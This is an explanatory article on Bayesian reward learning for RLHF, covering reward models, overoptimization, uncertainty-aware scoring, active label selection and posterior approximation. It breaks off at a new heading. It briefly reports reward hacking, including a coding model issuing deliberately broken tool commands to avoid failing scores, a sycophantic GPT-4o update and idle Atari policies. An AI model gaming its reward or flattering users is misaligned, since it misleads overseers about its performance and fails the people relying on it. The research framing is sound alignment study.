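# Bayesian RLHF and provable safety under continual learning

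## What are RLHF, Bayesian reward learning and continual learning?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Annotators read pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, on those choices to score answers. They then train the language model to write answers that score well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method's roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control.

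Ordinary RLHF learns a single reward function, the one that best fits the data. Bayesian reward learning keeps a probability distribution over many possible reward functions, which represents the uncertainty that remains after seeing the data. Continual learning means repeatedly updating a model on data that arrive over time. All three are relevant when a developer keeps retraining a deployed model on new human feedback and needs to know how much to trust the reward scores.

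### From comparisons to a trained model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard account of RLHF, which starts from a language model already trained on a large body of text and then on examples of good answers. This starting model is called the reference policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, which here are responses to a prompt. Developers draw two responses to the same prompt, an annotator picks one, and they repeat this over many prompts. In experiments reported in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), reward models fitted to fewer than about 2,000 such comparisons did barely better than chance.

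To turn choices into scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. A difference of zero gives a probability of 50%, a difference of 1.39 gives 80%, and a difference of −0.41 gives 40%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible under the formula. The formula uses only score differences, so the scores have no natural zero, and adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt does not change the probabilities. The reward model is often a copy of the language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. Fitting produces a point estimate, a single best-fitting reward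 function with no record of the others that fit nearly as well.

The last step trains the policy. Write x for the prompt, y for the response, π for the policy in training and π₀ for the reference policy. The aim is to

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over responses sampled from the new policy, of the logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under the new policy to its probability under the reference policy. It is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as they diverge. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for including it. The reward model is accurate only for responses like those it was fitted on, and without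 a penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

This objective has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The objective for a single prompt equals β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between π and the policy in the formula. The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two policies are the same, so the policy in the formula maximizes the objective.

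Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to write A or B, and A scores 1.39 higher. With β = 1, the best policy writes A four times as often as B. With β = 0.5 the ratio is sixteen, and with β = 0.1 it is about a million. A small β, meaning a weak penalty, turns a modest preference into near certainty and amplifies an error in the score difference in the same way.

Nobody can compute Z(x), which is a sum over every possible response, so developers approach the solution step by step. They sample responses, score them and make the high-scoring ones more likely. Rafailov and colleagues instead solved the formula for r and fitted the policy directly to the comparisons, which leaves the reward function implicit in the policy.

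### Reward overoptimization

The learned score is an imperfect proxy for what people want. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) defines overoptimization as the regime in which raising the learned reward strictly lowers the true reward. Overoptimization is also called reward hacking.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a mild case of a reward signal reinforcing behaviour that nobody intended. From GPT-5.1 onwards, the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. Staff traced the habit to a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, which scored answers with creature words above answers without them in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The habit also spread to responses where the personality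 was switched off.

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure the effect carefully. Because human labels are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human labelers, trained smaller reward models on its choices, and optimized policies against the smaller models. They could then measure the true, or gold, score at any point. It rose at first and later fell, while the learned score kept climbing. In their reinforcement-learning runs, the KL penalty did not fix this. The gold score at a given divergence from the starting policy was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty acted much like stopping early. They cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings.

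More comparisons help, but slowly. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence the developer allows, Aouad and colleagues found that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of K or log M, whichever is smaller. Collecting ten times as many comparisons adds only about 2.3 to log M. Raising K far above log M brings no further gain and risks overoptimization. This relationship closely fitted their experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and learned reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Both studies use a model instead of people to measure true quality, and real annotators may be less consistent than a model.

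### Prior, likelihood and posterior

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. A developer might therefore reasonably be unsure how often people prefer candour to flattery, which makes this a convenient example.

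Two hypotheses might describe an annotator who chooses between a candid answer and a flattering one. Under hypothesis 1, the annotator picks the candid answer 80% of the time, and under hypothesis 2, 40% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, hypothesis 1 is a reward function that scores the candid answer 1.39 higher than the flattering one, and hypothesis 2 is a reward function that scores it 0.41 lower.

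The prior is the probability of each hypothesis before any data arrive, here 50/50. The likelihood is the probability of the observed choices if a given hypothesis is true. The posterior is the probability of each hypothesis after the data arrive. Bayes' rule calculates it by multiplying each prior by its likelihood, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one. Suppose the annotator picks the candid answer in three comparisons out of four.

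| | Hypothesis 1 (80%) | Hypothesis 2 (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Likelihood | 0.8³ × 0.2 = 0.1024 | 0.4³ × 0.6 = 0.0384 |
| Prior × likelihood | 0.0512 | 0.0192 |
| Posterior | 0.73 | 0.27 |

A point estimate would keep hypothesis 1 and discard hypothesis 2. The posterior keeps a 27% chance that this annotator leans towards flattery. Averaging over both hypotheses gives a probability of 0.73 × 0.8 + 0.27 × 0.4, or about 69%, that the annotator will choose the candid answer in the next comparison.

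That forecast mixes two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of data and shrinks as relevant data arrive. After 30 candid choices out of 40, the same proportion as before, hypothesis 1 would have a posterior probability above 0.9999. Irreducible, or aleatoric, uncertainty remains however much data arrive. Even a developer certain of hypothesis 1 could not predict which one choice in five would go the other way.

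An ordinary reward model doesn't separate these two kinds of uncertainty. If its scores imply a 50% preference between two responses, annotators may be divided, or the model may never have met anything similar. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for measuring this uncertainty, argues that most reward models overlook the epistemic part. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* and argue for replacing the single score with a probability distribution over scores for each prompt and response. The calculation above took one line of arithmetic for each of two hypotheses. A large reward model has billions of adjustable numbers instead, so nobody can compute its posterior exactly.

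### Where Bayesian reward learning came from

Bayesian reward learning is older than RLHF for language models. It grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward function an expert is pursuing from the expert's behaviour. Early methods returned a single reward function. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir argued that behaviour seldom contains enough information to identify just one. They gave the example of a four-state system in which the expert keeps returning to one part of the map. A high reward in any one of three states would explain this behaviour equally well, so they argued that the method should return a distribution over reward functions.

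Ramachandran and Amir's likelihood assumes a competent but fallible expert. For a candidate reward function R, let Q(s, a) be the total future reward, with later rewards discounted, the expert can collect by taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. The expert takes that action with probability proportional to exp(α · Q(s, a)), where α expresses confidence in the expert's skill. Multiplying these probabilities over all observed actions and then by the prior gives the posterior, up to a constant. They also proved that if the goal is to act well in the expert's place, the policy with the smallest expected loss is the one that is optimal for the reward function averaged over the posterior.

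The likelihood is hard to evaluate because it depends on Q, and computing Q means solving a new planning problem for each candidate reward function. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, avoided this planning by using recorded attempts at a task, with statements of which attempt was better, as evidence. They used the Bradley-Terry formula as the likelihood, which only requires adding up a candidate function's rewards along each recording and comparing the totals. Earlier researchers had also learned from comparisons, some using Bayesian inference over a few hand-built features of the task and others using deep networks without a posterior. Brown and colleagues combined the two approaches for Atari games played from screen images. RLHF applies the same likelihood to pairs of responses.

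### Continual learning, and what changes

The methods described so far assume one batch of comparisons and one round of training. Continual learning does not. *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (2026) defines it as incrementally updating a model from a non-stationary data stream, meaning one whose statistical properties may change over time. The classic problem is catastrophic forgetting, a sharp loss of performance on earlier tasks after training on later ones. A model needs enough plasticity to learn new material and enough stability to retain the old, but increasing one tends to reduce the other.

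How much a model seems to have forgotten also depends on which part of the network is measured. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, trained language models on sequences of classification tasks, then froze each network and retrained only its output layer. This closed 96–99% of the gap to a model trained on all the tasks at once for methods that replay old examples or imitate the earlier model, and about three quarters of it for plain sequential training. Much of the apparent forgetting was therefore in the output layer. A reward model is also a large network with a small output layer, but Kim and colleagues did not test reward models.

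Commercial systems already work this way. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, turns its users' reactions into reward signals for its model Composer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor can release a new version of the model as often as every five hours. They also report reward hacking. The training process used to discard examples in which the model issued an invalid command to a tool, so the model learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a bad score. Cursor now counts such commands as failures.

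In a system like this, three different things can change, and it pays to keep them apart.

- The reward model changes when developers refit it to new comparisons. In the Bayesian version, the posterior changes.
- The policy changes with every round of training. Its responses drift away from those that annotators compared earlier, so an unchanged reward model may have to score kinds of text for which it has little evidence.
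- Human preferences change too. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* notes that they drift during and after labelling and depend on context and framing. The annotator in the example might choose candour 80% of the time in spring and 40% by autumn, and then neither hypothesis describes the whole record.

Developers decide on the first two changes and can log them. The third happens outside the system, and developers learn of it only through further choices by annotators and users.

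A safety guarantee is a proved statement that, under listed assumptions, a defined harm stays below a bound with at least a stated probability. A good estimate alone does not provide this. The question is whether a posterior over reward functions can support such a guarantee while the reward model, the policy and the preferences keep changing.

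## What does a distribution over rewards offer that a single estimate does not?

If a policy only has to maximize expected reward, the answer is very little. The RLHF objective is linear in the reward, so averaging it over many possible reward functions gives the same result as using their average:

average over the posterior of (E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)) = E[r̄(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r̄ is the posterior mean of the reward. A developer could compute r̄, delete the posterior and train exactly the same policy. Ramachandran and Amir's theorem about acting in an expert's place uses the same fact. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) warns that maximizing expected reward ignores the uncertainty its method is meant to measure.

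In the earlier example of a candid and a flattering answer, the posterior gave a 73% chance that the candid answer scores 1.39 higher and a 27% chance that it scores 0.41 lower, so the mean difference is 0.90. With β = 0.5 and a reference policy equally likely to write either answer, the best policy for this mean difference gives the candid answer six times as often as the flattering one. Using only the best-fitting hypothesis would raise that ratio to sixteen, so averaging makes the policy more moderate. But an ordinary reward model with a score difference of 0.90 would give the same policy as averaging.

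The spread of the posterior matters only if the developer uses it. In evaluation, it can show risks that the mean does not. The policy just described scores 0.77 higher on average than a policy that always flatters, but there is a 27% chance that it really scores 0.35 lower. The developer can also make training more cautious by lowering the scores of uncertain responses or, conversely, seek out uncertain responses when choosing which comparisons to request from annotators.

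### Turning a distribution into one score

Training with a KL penalty needs a single score for each response, so a developer who wants the spread to count has to build it into that score. Hahami and colleagues derived such a score, which they call the effective reward, in two ways. The results differ only in sign:

r̃(x, y) = ± β log E[exp(± r(x, y) / β)]

The expectation is over the reward distribution for that prompt and response. The version with plus signs raises the scores of uncertain responses, and the version with minus signs lowers them.

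The plus version comes from control as inference, which treats choosing actions as a probability problem. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) is the standard tutorial. The method introduces an imaginary yes-or-no variable O for whether a response is optimal, then infers which response the policy probably wrote, given that O is yes. The derivation has four steps.

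1. Shift the rewards so that the highest possible reward is zero, and let the probability that O is yes be exp(r/β). The shift keeps this probability from exceeding one.
2. The true r is unknown, so average over its distribution. The probability that O is yes becomes E[exp(r/β)].
3. Apply Bayes' rule with the reference policy as the prior. The resulting policy is proportional to π₀(y | x) · E[exp(r/β)].
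4. Compare this with the ordinary RLHF solution, which is proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r/β). The two match if the reward in the ordinary solution is β log E[exp(r/β)].

Uncertainty raises the score because the calculation assumes the response was optimal. Under that assumption, the reward functions that score it highly become more probable and dominate the average, much as a lottery ticket looks valuable if you assume it won. Levine describes the same effect when the next state of the environment is uncertain. One possible outcome with a very high value can outweigh several likely, terrible ones, which leads the agent to take extreme risks.

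The minus version comes from robust optimization, which prepares for the worst plausible case. Let p be the believed distribution of the reward. An imaginary adversary may replace p with a less favourable distribution Q, at a cost of β times the KL divergence between them:

r̃(x, y) = minimum over Q of (E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p))

The adversary's best choice, Q*, is proportional to p(r) · exp(−r/β), which is p tilted towards low rewards. For any Q, the expression in brackets equals −β log E[exp(−r/β)] plus β times the KL divergence between Q and Q*. That divergence is zero only when Q equals Q*, so the minimum is −β log E[exp(−r/β)]. As β decreases, the penalty for moving away from p weakens, and Q* goes from staying close to p to putting almost all the probability on the worst reward.

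If the reward has a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then E[exp(t · r)] = exp(μt + σ²t²/2). Setting t to 1/β or −1/β gives a simple rule:

r̃ = μ ± σ² / (2β)

Suppose β = 0.5, so that the adjustment equals the variance. Response A has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and response B has a mean of 1.3 and a standard deviation of 1.0. The last column assumes that the reference policy is equally likely to generate either response.

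| Rule | Score of A | Score of B | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 1.30 | writes B 1.8 times as often as A |
| Pessimistic | 0.96 | 0.30 | writes A 3.7 times as often as B |
| Optimistic | 1.04 | 2.30 | writes B 12 times as often as A |

In this calculation, β sets both the KL penalty for leaving the reference policy and the degree of pessimism. If β rises above 1.6, the pessimistic rule prefers B too. Hahami and colleagues use one value for both for simplicity, but note that the two can differ. A developer who wants a weak KL penalty and mild pessimism has to set them separately.

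The same choice of sign appears elsewhere in reinforcement learning. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses an exponential utility function whose one parameter determines whether an agent seeks or avoids the risk that comes from its own ignorance. *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (2023) adds a multiple of the posterior standard deviation to the estimated value of a policy. A positive multiple leads to exploration and a negative one to what the paper calls "anti-exploration".

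### Rules for ensembles

Many developers approximate the posterior with an ensemble, a set of reward models that score the same response separately. Earlier researchers had proposed three ways to combine the scores, and Hahami and colleagues showed that all three are special cases of the pessimistic formula.

- Averaging the scores is the limit of a very large β, where the adversary can change nothing.
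- Taking the lowest score is the limit of a very small β, where the adversary can do anything.
- Subtracting a multiple λ of the variance from the mean is the Gaussian case. The formula fixes λ at 1/(2β), whereas developers had treated it as a free setting.

The Gaussian shortcut can fail badly when the scores are not Gaussian. Suppose eight models give a response a score of 1 and two give it −1. The mean is 0.6 and the variance is 0.64. With β = 0.1, the exact pessimistic score is −0.84, close to the lowest score in the ensemble. The shortcut gives −2.6, far below any of the ten scores. The variance is also hard to estimate from a small ensemble. With five models, the typical error is about 71% of the true variance. Even so, Hahami and colleagues recommend the shortcut for small ensembles, because estimates of the distribution's finer shape are even less accurate.

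### What caution buys, and what it needs

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested a method for cautious planning on a simulated robot. The method treats the reward function a designer writes as evidence of what the designer wants, and infers a posterior over the true reward function. In their example, the designer writes a reward function for maps of dirt and grass, and the robot then encounters a map that also contains lava. The earlier maps give no information about lava's value, so it remains highly uncertain under the posterior. The robot samples reward functions from the posterior and chooses the plan that does best under the worst of them. It entered lava less often than a robot that followed the written reward function literally.

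The same caution would keep the robot away from a pot of gold that the designer had forgotten to mention. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore expected that a robot would also need to ask the designer follow-up questions.

They found a second difficulty, which matters more for RLHF. Pessimism requires a zero point, and Bradley-Terry scores have none, so a developer has to decide which response carries the uncertainty. In the example of the candid and flattering answers with β = 0.5, the same posterior gives different policies depending on this choice. If the flattering answer has a fixed score of zero, all the uncertainty falls on the candid answer, and the pessimistic policy is candid only 1.5 times as often as it flatters. The ratio rises to twelve if the candid answer is fixed at zero instead, and is about five if the zero is midway between the two answers.

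Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared several zero points for the robot and found that the typical behaviour on the training maps worked best, though they expected the right choice to depend on the situation. For a language model, the average score of the reference policy's responses is a natural counterpart. Subtracting each response's variance also involves choosing a zero point, though the developer may not realise it.

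### Why uncertainty is useful for learning

*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) gives a small example of why an agent might seek out uncertainty. An agent chooses repeatedly among many actions. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives either 2 every time or −2 every time, with equal probability. The rest give slightly less than 1. The posterior mean for action 2 is zero, so an agent that goes by the mean always chooses action 1 and never learns what action 2 gives. Trying action 2 once would reveal its reward. If action 2 is bad, the agent gets 3 less in that one round than action 1 would have given. If it is good, the agent gets 1 more in every round. Trying action 2 first is the best plan whenever there are more than six rounds.

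The optimistic effective reward accounts for this. With β = 1, action 2 has an effective reward of about 1.3, compared with 1 for action 1. O'Donoghue and colleagues point out that popular versions of control as inference lack this property. They put the mean reward inside the exponential, which discards the uncertainty before it can affect the choice, so when many other actions are available, the agent almost never tries action 2.

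In RLHF, the developer can choose which pairs of responses annotators compare. A pair is useful when the candidate reward functions predict different choices. If they all give each response a 50% chance of being preferred, the annotator's choice doesn't help show which function is right. If half give the first response a 90% chance and half give it 10%, a single choice is strong evidence for one half over the other.

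### "Efficient Exploration at Scale"

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested this idea in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, using a 9-billion-parameter Gemma language model. Their reward model is an epistemic neural network, which can give many different scores for the same response. Its main scoring head is a small network that turns the language model's internal representation of a response into a score. A hundred variants each adjust that score with two more networks, one random and fixed, the other trained on the comparisons. The random networks keep the variants' scores different where data are scarce. Together, these networks add less than 5% to the number of parameters.

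The policy generates sixteen responses to each prompt. Each variant then predicts the annotator's choice for every possible pair, and the system requests a label for the pair where the predictions vary most. In one example, the task is to classify a remark about drinking water as positive or negative. The least informative pair is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the most informative is "positive" and "Neutral."

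The method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match ordinary RLHF with 200,000, but only part of this reduction comes from using uncertainty. The rest comes from learning online. Ordinary RLHF was offline, meaning that it collected all its comparisons on responses from the starting model. Asghari and colleagues also ran an online version that chose pairs at random and updated the reward model and the policy after every batch of 64 comparisons, so that annotators always compared recent responses. This version did much better than offline RLHF without using uncertainty, though it relied on a small positive constant added to the training signal, without which performance eventually collapsed. Using uncertainty to choose the pairs improved performance further.

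A reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback did all the labelling in place of human annotators. Its choices followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, and it also evaluated the finished policies. Real annotators may fit the formula less well, which would make disagreement among the variants a poorer guide to which questions are worth asking.

Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold reduction in labels, from 1 billion to 1 million, for the same performance. They extrapolated this figure by fitting a simple curve to each method's results and extending both curves, the offline one to 5,000 times the largest dataset in the experiment. Small errors in the fitted slopes would change the projection greatly.

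### Does active choice reliably help?

Results from other experiments are mixed. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that active selection had little or no benefit over random pairs in an online form of direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the policy directly to comparisons, with models of up to 7 billion parameters. Active selection also made each round of training about twenty times slower. The selection rule first picked prompts on which the policy's responses varied most, and then pairs with a large gap in estimated reward. Neither quantity measures epistemic uncertainty, since a request for a poem has many possible answers even when there is no uncertainty about how good each one is. The result is therefore stronger evidence against that rule than against using a posterior. The rule did prevent occasional collapses in the general ability of a 2-billion-parameter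 model.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. They drew responses from thirty language models, estimated reward uncertainty with an ensemble, and had another language model label the chosen pairs. They used each set of labels both to fine-tune a policy with DPO and to train a separate reward model. The table gives the improvement over the starting model on a scale from 0 to 1.

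| How the pair is chosen | Fine-tuned policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain outcome | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Best response in one posterior sample, worst in another | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Largest quality gap in the best case | +0.120 | +0.339 |

Choosing the most uncertain pair produced a worse policy than choosing at random. It produced a slightly better reward model, but the difference fell just short of the level Melikidze and colleagues treat as significant. The two rules that selected for a large gap in quality did far better, beating 60,000 random pairs with 5,000 to 10,000. These rules still use the posterior, but to find pairs where one response is probably much better than the other.

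The conflict with Asghari and colleagues probably comes from how each system uses its labels. DPO trains the policy on the same pair that the annotator compared, so the pair has to be good training data as well as informative to label. Two responses of uncertain and similar quality are poor training data. Asghari and colleagues keep a separate reward model, which lets them ask annotators about uncertain pairs and also train the policy on pairs that the reward model scores far apart.

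Theory suggests that a learner using only a point estimate can sometimes explore well enough. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied a learner that repeatedly fits one preference model and trains the policy on it unmodified. The learner's total shortfall against the best policy grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, a rate that earlier analyses had reached with optimism. This is possible because of the KL penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy can change the probability of any response by at most a factor of exp(1/β) from its value under the reference policy, so it keeps sampling everything the reference policy samples. In *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, Kang (2026) proved that if the learner only has to identify the best response, the total shortfall stays below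 a fixed limit however long the learner runs.

Both proofs assume that the true preferences are among the candidates the learner considers. Kang also assumes that the best response to each prompt beats every other by a fixed margin, which is implausible for text, where changing one word often makes no difference to quality. The protection from the KL penalty also weakens quickly as β falls, because the factor exp(1/β) grows from about 7 when β is 0.5 to about 22,000 when β is 0.1. A response that the reference policy almost never produces may stay too rare for anyone to compare.

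### Exploration bonuses

An exploration bonus is meant to reach those rare responses by raising their rewards. The most direct kind adds the reward model's uncertainty to the score, as the optimistic formula does. Because good uncertainty estimates take a lot of compute for large models, some researchers instead fit the reward model with an added term that favours reward functions under which the best attainable policy would score highly.

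Li, Oh and Li (2025) proved in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* that this less compute-intensive bonus has no effect on the policy under the usual KL penalty. Because rewards have no fixed zero point, fitting can satisfy the bonus by raising the scores of all responses to a prompt equally, which leaves the policy unchanged. With some other penalties, the bonus is counterproductive and pushes the policy back towards responses that the reference policy already produces often. Li and colleagues proposed a corrected bonus that favours responses the reference policy rarely produces. In their experiments, it made the policy sample such responses more often and generally improved the trained models.

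The correction uses rarity as a proxy for uncertainty, but the two don't always match. A reward model's estimate may have little uncertainty for a rare string of gibberish, which is clearly bad, and a lot for a common kind of answer that annotators have seldom compared.

### Exploring without training on ignorance

In the earlier example, the reward for response B has a standard deviation of 1.0. Because of this uncertainty, a pessimistic objective steers the policy away from B, while a developer who wants to explore would show B to annotators.

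If the pessimistic policy also supplies the responses for comparison, only about a fifth of them are B, and heavier pessimism makes B rarer. The policy may then avoid a good response for a long time because nobody has checked it. Suppose annotators do compare B with other responses, and its mean stays at 1.3 while its standard deviation falls to 0.4. Its pessimistic score rises from 0.30 to 1.14, above A's 0.96, and the policy now favors B. If B does badly in the comparisons, its mean falls, and there is better evidence for avoiding it.

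Someone has to read the uncertain responses in the meantime. A bad response poses little risk to a paid annotator who knows it is a draft, but a company that learns from its users' reactions, as Cursor does, tests uncertain responses on people who rely on them. If the model can run commands, it may do damage before anyone rates the result.

A developer can avoid much of this conflict by using the spread of the posterior twice, once to choose comparisons for annotators and once to lower the rewards that train the released model. Asghari and colleagues' system uses uncertainty only to choose which pairs to label, and it trains the policy on the main reward estimate with no deduction for uncertainty. An exploration bonus is riskier because it trains the policy itself to write responses whose rewards are most uncertain. The reward model will overrate some of these responses, and releasing the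 exploring policy would show them to users before annotators had caught the error.

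## Can the posterior be computed for a large reward model?

Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a large reward model. Developers usually either compute an approximate posterior over a small part of the network and treat the rest as known, or train several reward models and use the spread of their scores to estimate uncertainty. Both approaches need little enough compute to be practical, but both can miss an error that all the candidate reward functions share.

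### Four obstacles

Classical Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning has to solve a planning problem for every reward function it tries. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, estimate that drawing one posterior sample for an Atari game would take more than ten hours of training. At that rate, 100,000 samples would take over a century. RLHF avoids this obstacle by learning from comparisons.

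Bayes' rule divides by the sum of prior times likelihood over all hypotheses, which was 0.0704 in the example with two kinds of annotator. For a neural network, every possible setting of the weights (its adjustable numbers) is a hypothesis, so the sum becomes an integral with one dimension per weight. This integral has no closed form, and computing it by brute force is infeasible because trying ten values for each of only 100 weights would take 10¹⁰⁰ evaluations.

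*Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021), a short primer, describes Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a method that avoids computing the integral. MCMC moves randomly through settings of the weights so that, in the long run, it visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Each step needs only the ratio of two posterior probabilities, so the integral cancels. In the earlier example, hypothesis 1 is 0.0512/0.0192, or about 2.7, times as probable as hypothesis 2, and we don't need the total to work this out. But the reward model has to score all the compared responses again at every step. With 200,000 pairwise comparisons and 100,000 steps, it would have to score 40 billion responses.

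Storage is a problem too. A Gaussian approximation to the posterior needs a covariance matrix, which records the uncertainty in each weight and how each pair of weights varies together. For a model with 9 billion weights, this matrix has about 8 × 10¹⁹ entries. At four bytes per entry, it would fill about 320 million one-terabyte drives. The matrix for a last layer with 4,096 weights has about 17 million entries and takes up 67 megabytes.

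Finally, comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt. If one reward model scores two responses 1 and 0 and another scores them 6 and 5, both make the same predictions about annotators. Yet the standard deviation of the first response's score is 3.5, which looks like severe uncertainty. Taking the lowest score in the ensemble also fails, because it always picks the first model and ignores the second. *RewardUQ* recommends adding a training term that pulls every model's scores towards zero, which it says developers often overlook. Developers can also measure the uncertainty of the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, because the constant then cancels.

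### Bayesian REX

Brown and colleagues made MCMC fast enough for Atari games by applying it only to the last layer of the reward network. Their method, Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (Bayesian REX), starts from twelve recorded attempts at a game, which give 66 pairwise comparisons. It works in three stages.

1. Train a network to summarize what is on the screen as 64 numbers, called features. Because 66 comparisons are too few to learn good features from, the network also trains on tasks that need no labels. These include inferring the player's action from two successive screens and estimating how much time separates two screens.
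2. Freeze the network and define the reward of a screen as a weighted sum of its features. The reward of a whole recording is then w · Φ, where w is the list of 64 weights and Φ is the sum of the features over the recording. Φ never changes, so one calculation per recording is enough.
3. Run MCMC over w. Each step adds a little random noise to the current weights and compares the posterior probability of the new weights with that of the old. It accepts the new weights if they are more probable, and otherwise accepts them with a probability equal to the ratio.

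Scoring the twelve recordings takes 768 multiplications per step and doesn't require running the network again. A laptop produced 100,000 samples in about five minutes.

Brown and colleagues trained game-playing policies on the posterior mean reward. These policies beat the best recording in all five games tested. In Breakout, for example, they scored 391, while the best recording scored 32. In three of the five games, they also beat a point-estimate method given the same recordings. Training on the mean does not use the posterior's spread, so these scores are not evidence that uncertainty helps.

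The spread matters when the samples are used to evaluate a policy. Averaging Φ over 100 games played by the policy and multiplying by each sampled w gives a distribution over the policy's expected return. The 5th percentile of that distribution is a lower bound that holds with 95% posterior probability. To test whether the bound could expose reward hacking, Brown and colleagues included a policy that does nothing. In several games, doing nothing keeps the player alive for a very long time, so a reward function that gives a small reward for every step will assign this policy a high return.

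| Game | Policy | Mean predicted return | 5th percentile | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Partly trained | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Beam Rider | Does nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Seaquest | Partly trained | 55.8 | 25.3 | 888 |
| Seaquest | Does nothing | 2,471.6 | 842.5 | 0 |
| Breakout | Partly trained | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41 |
| Breakout | Does nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Breakout | Trained on the best-fitting reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401 |

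In Beam Rider, a policy that does nothing scored well on mean return but poorly on the lower bound. In Seaquest, the lower bound failed completely because at least 95% of the sampled reward functions gave the idle policy a return of 842.5 or more, so the posterior put high probability on a wrong result. In Breakout, the best policy scored poorly on the lower bound, probably because no recording came close to its level of play. Adding a ranked recording of the idle policy corrected the Seaquest result, and adding one recording each of the idle and the best policy corrected the Breakout result.

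Brown and colleagues state that their bounds are safe only if the features are good, MCMC explores the posterior quickly enough, and the preferences are accurate. The preferences in their experiments were accurate because the rankings came from the true game scores. They left how to detect a missing relevant feature for future work.

### The Laplace approximation

For language models, researchers more often use the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a Gaussian. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) give the derivation in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*.

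1. Train the reward model as usual, with a Gaussian prior on its weights θ. This finds θ*, the most probable setting.
2. Approximate the logarithm of the posterior near θ* by a quadratic. The slope is zero at the peak, which leaves log p(θ | data) ≈ constant − ½ (θ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ − θ*). Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log posterior, which measures how sharply the peak curves in each direction.
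3. Take the exponential of both sides. The result is a Gaussian with mean θ* and covariance H⁻¹. Its normalizing constant has a known formula, so the integral is no longer an obstacle.

The example of the candid and flattering answers has one unknown, the score difference. If its prior is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the Hessian is n · p(1 − p) + 1, where n is the number of comparisons and p is the predicted probability that the candid answer is chosen.

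| Candid choices | Most probable difference | Hessian | Standard deviation | Chance that the annotator leans towards flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 4 | 0.51 | 1.94 | 0.72 | 24% |
| 30 of 40 | 0.97 | 8.96 | 0.33 | 0.2% |

More data make the peak sharper and the Gaussian narrower. The prior pulls the estimate towards zero, more strongly when data are scarce. Without the prior, the best estimate would be 1.10 in both rows.

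### The last-layer version

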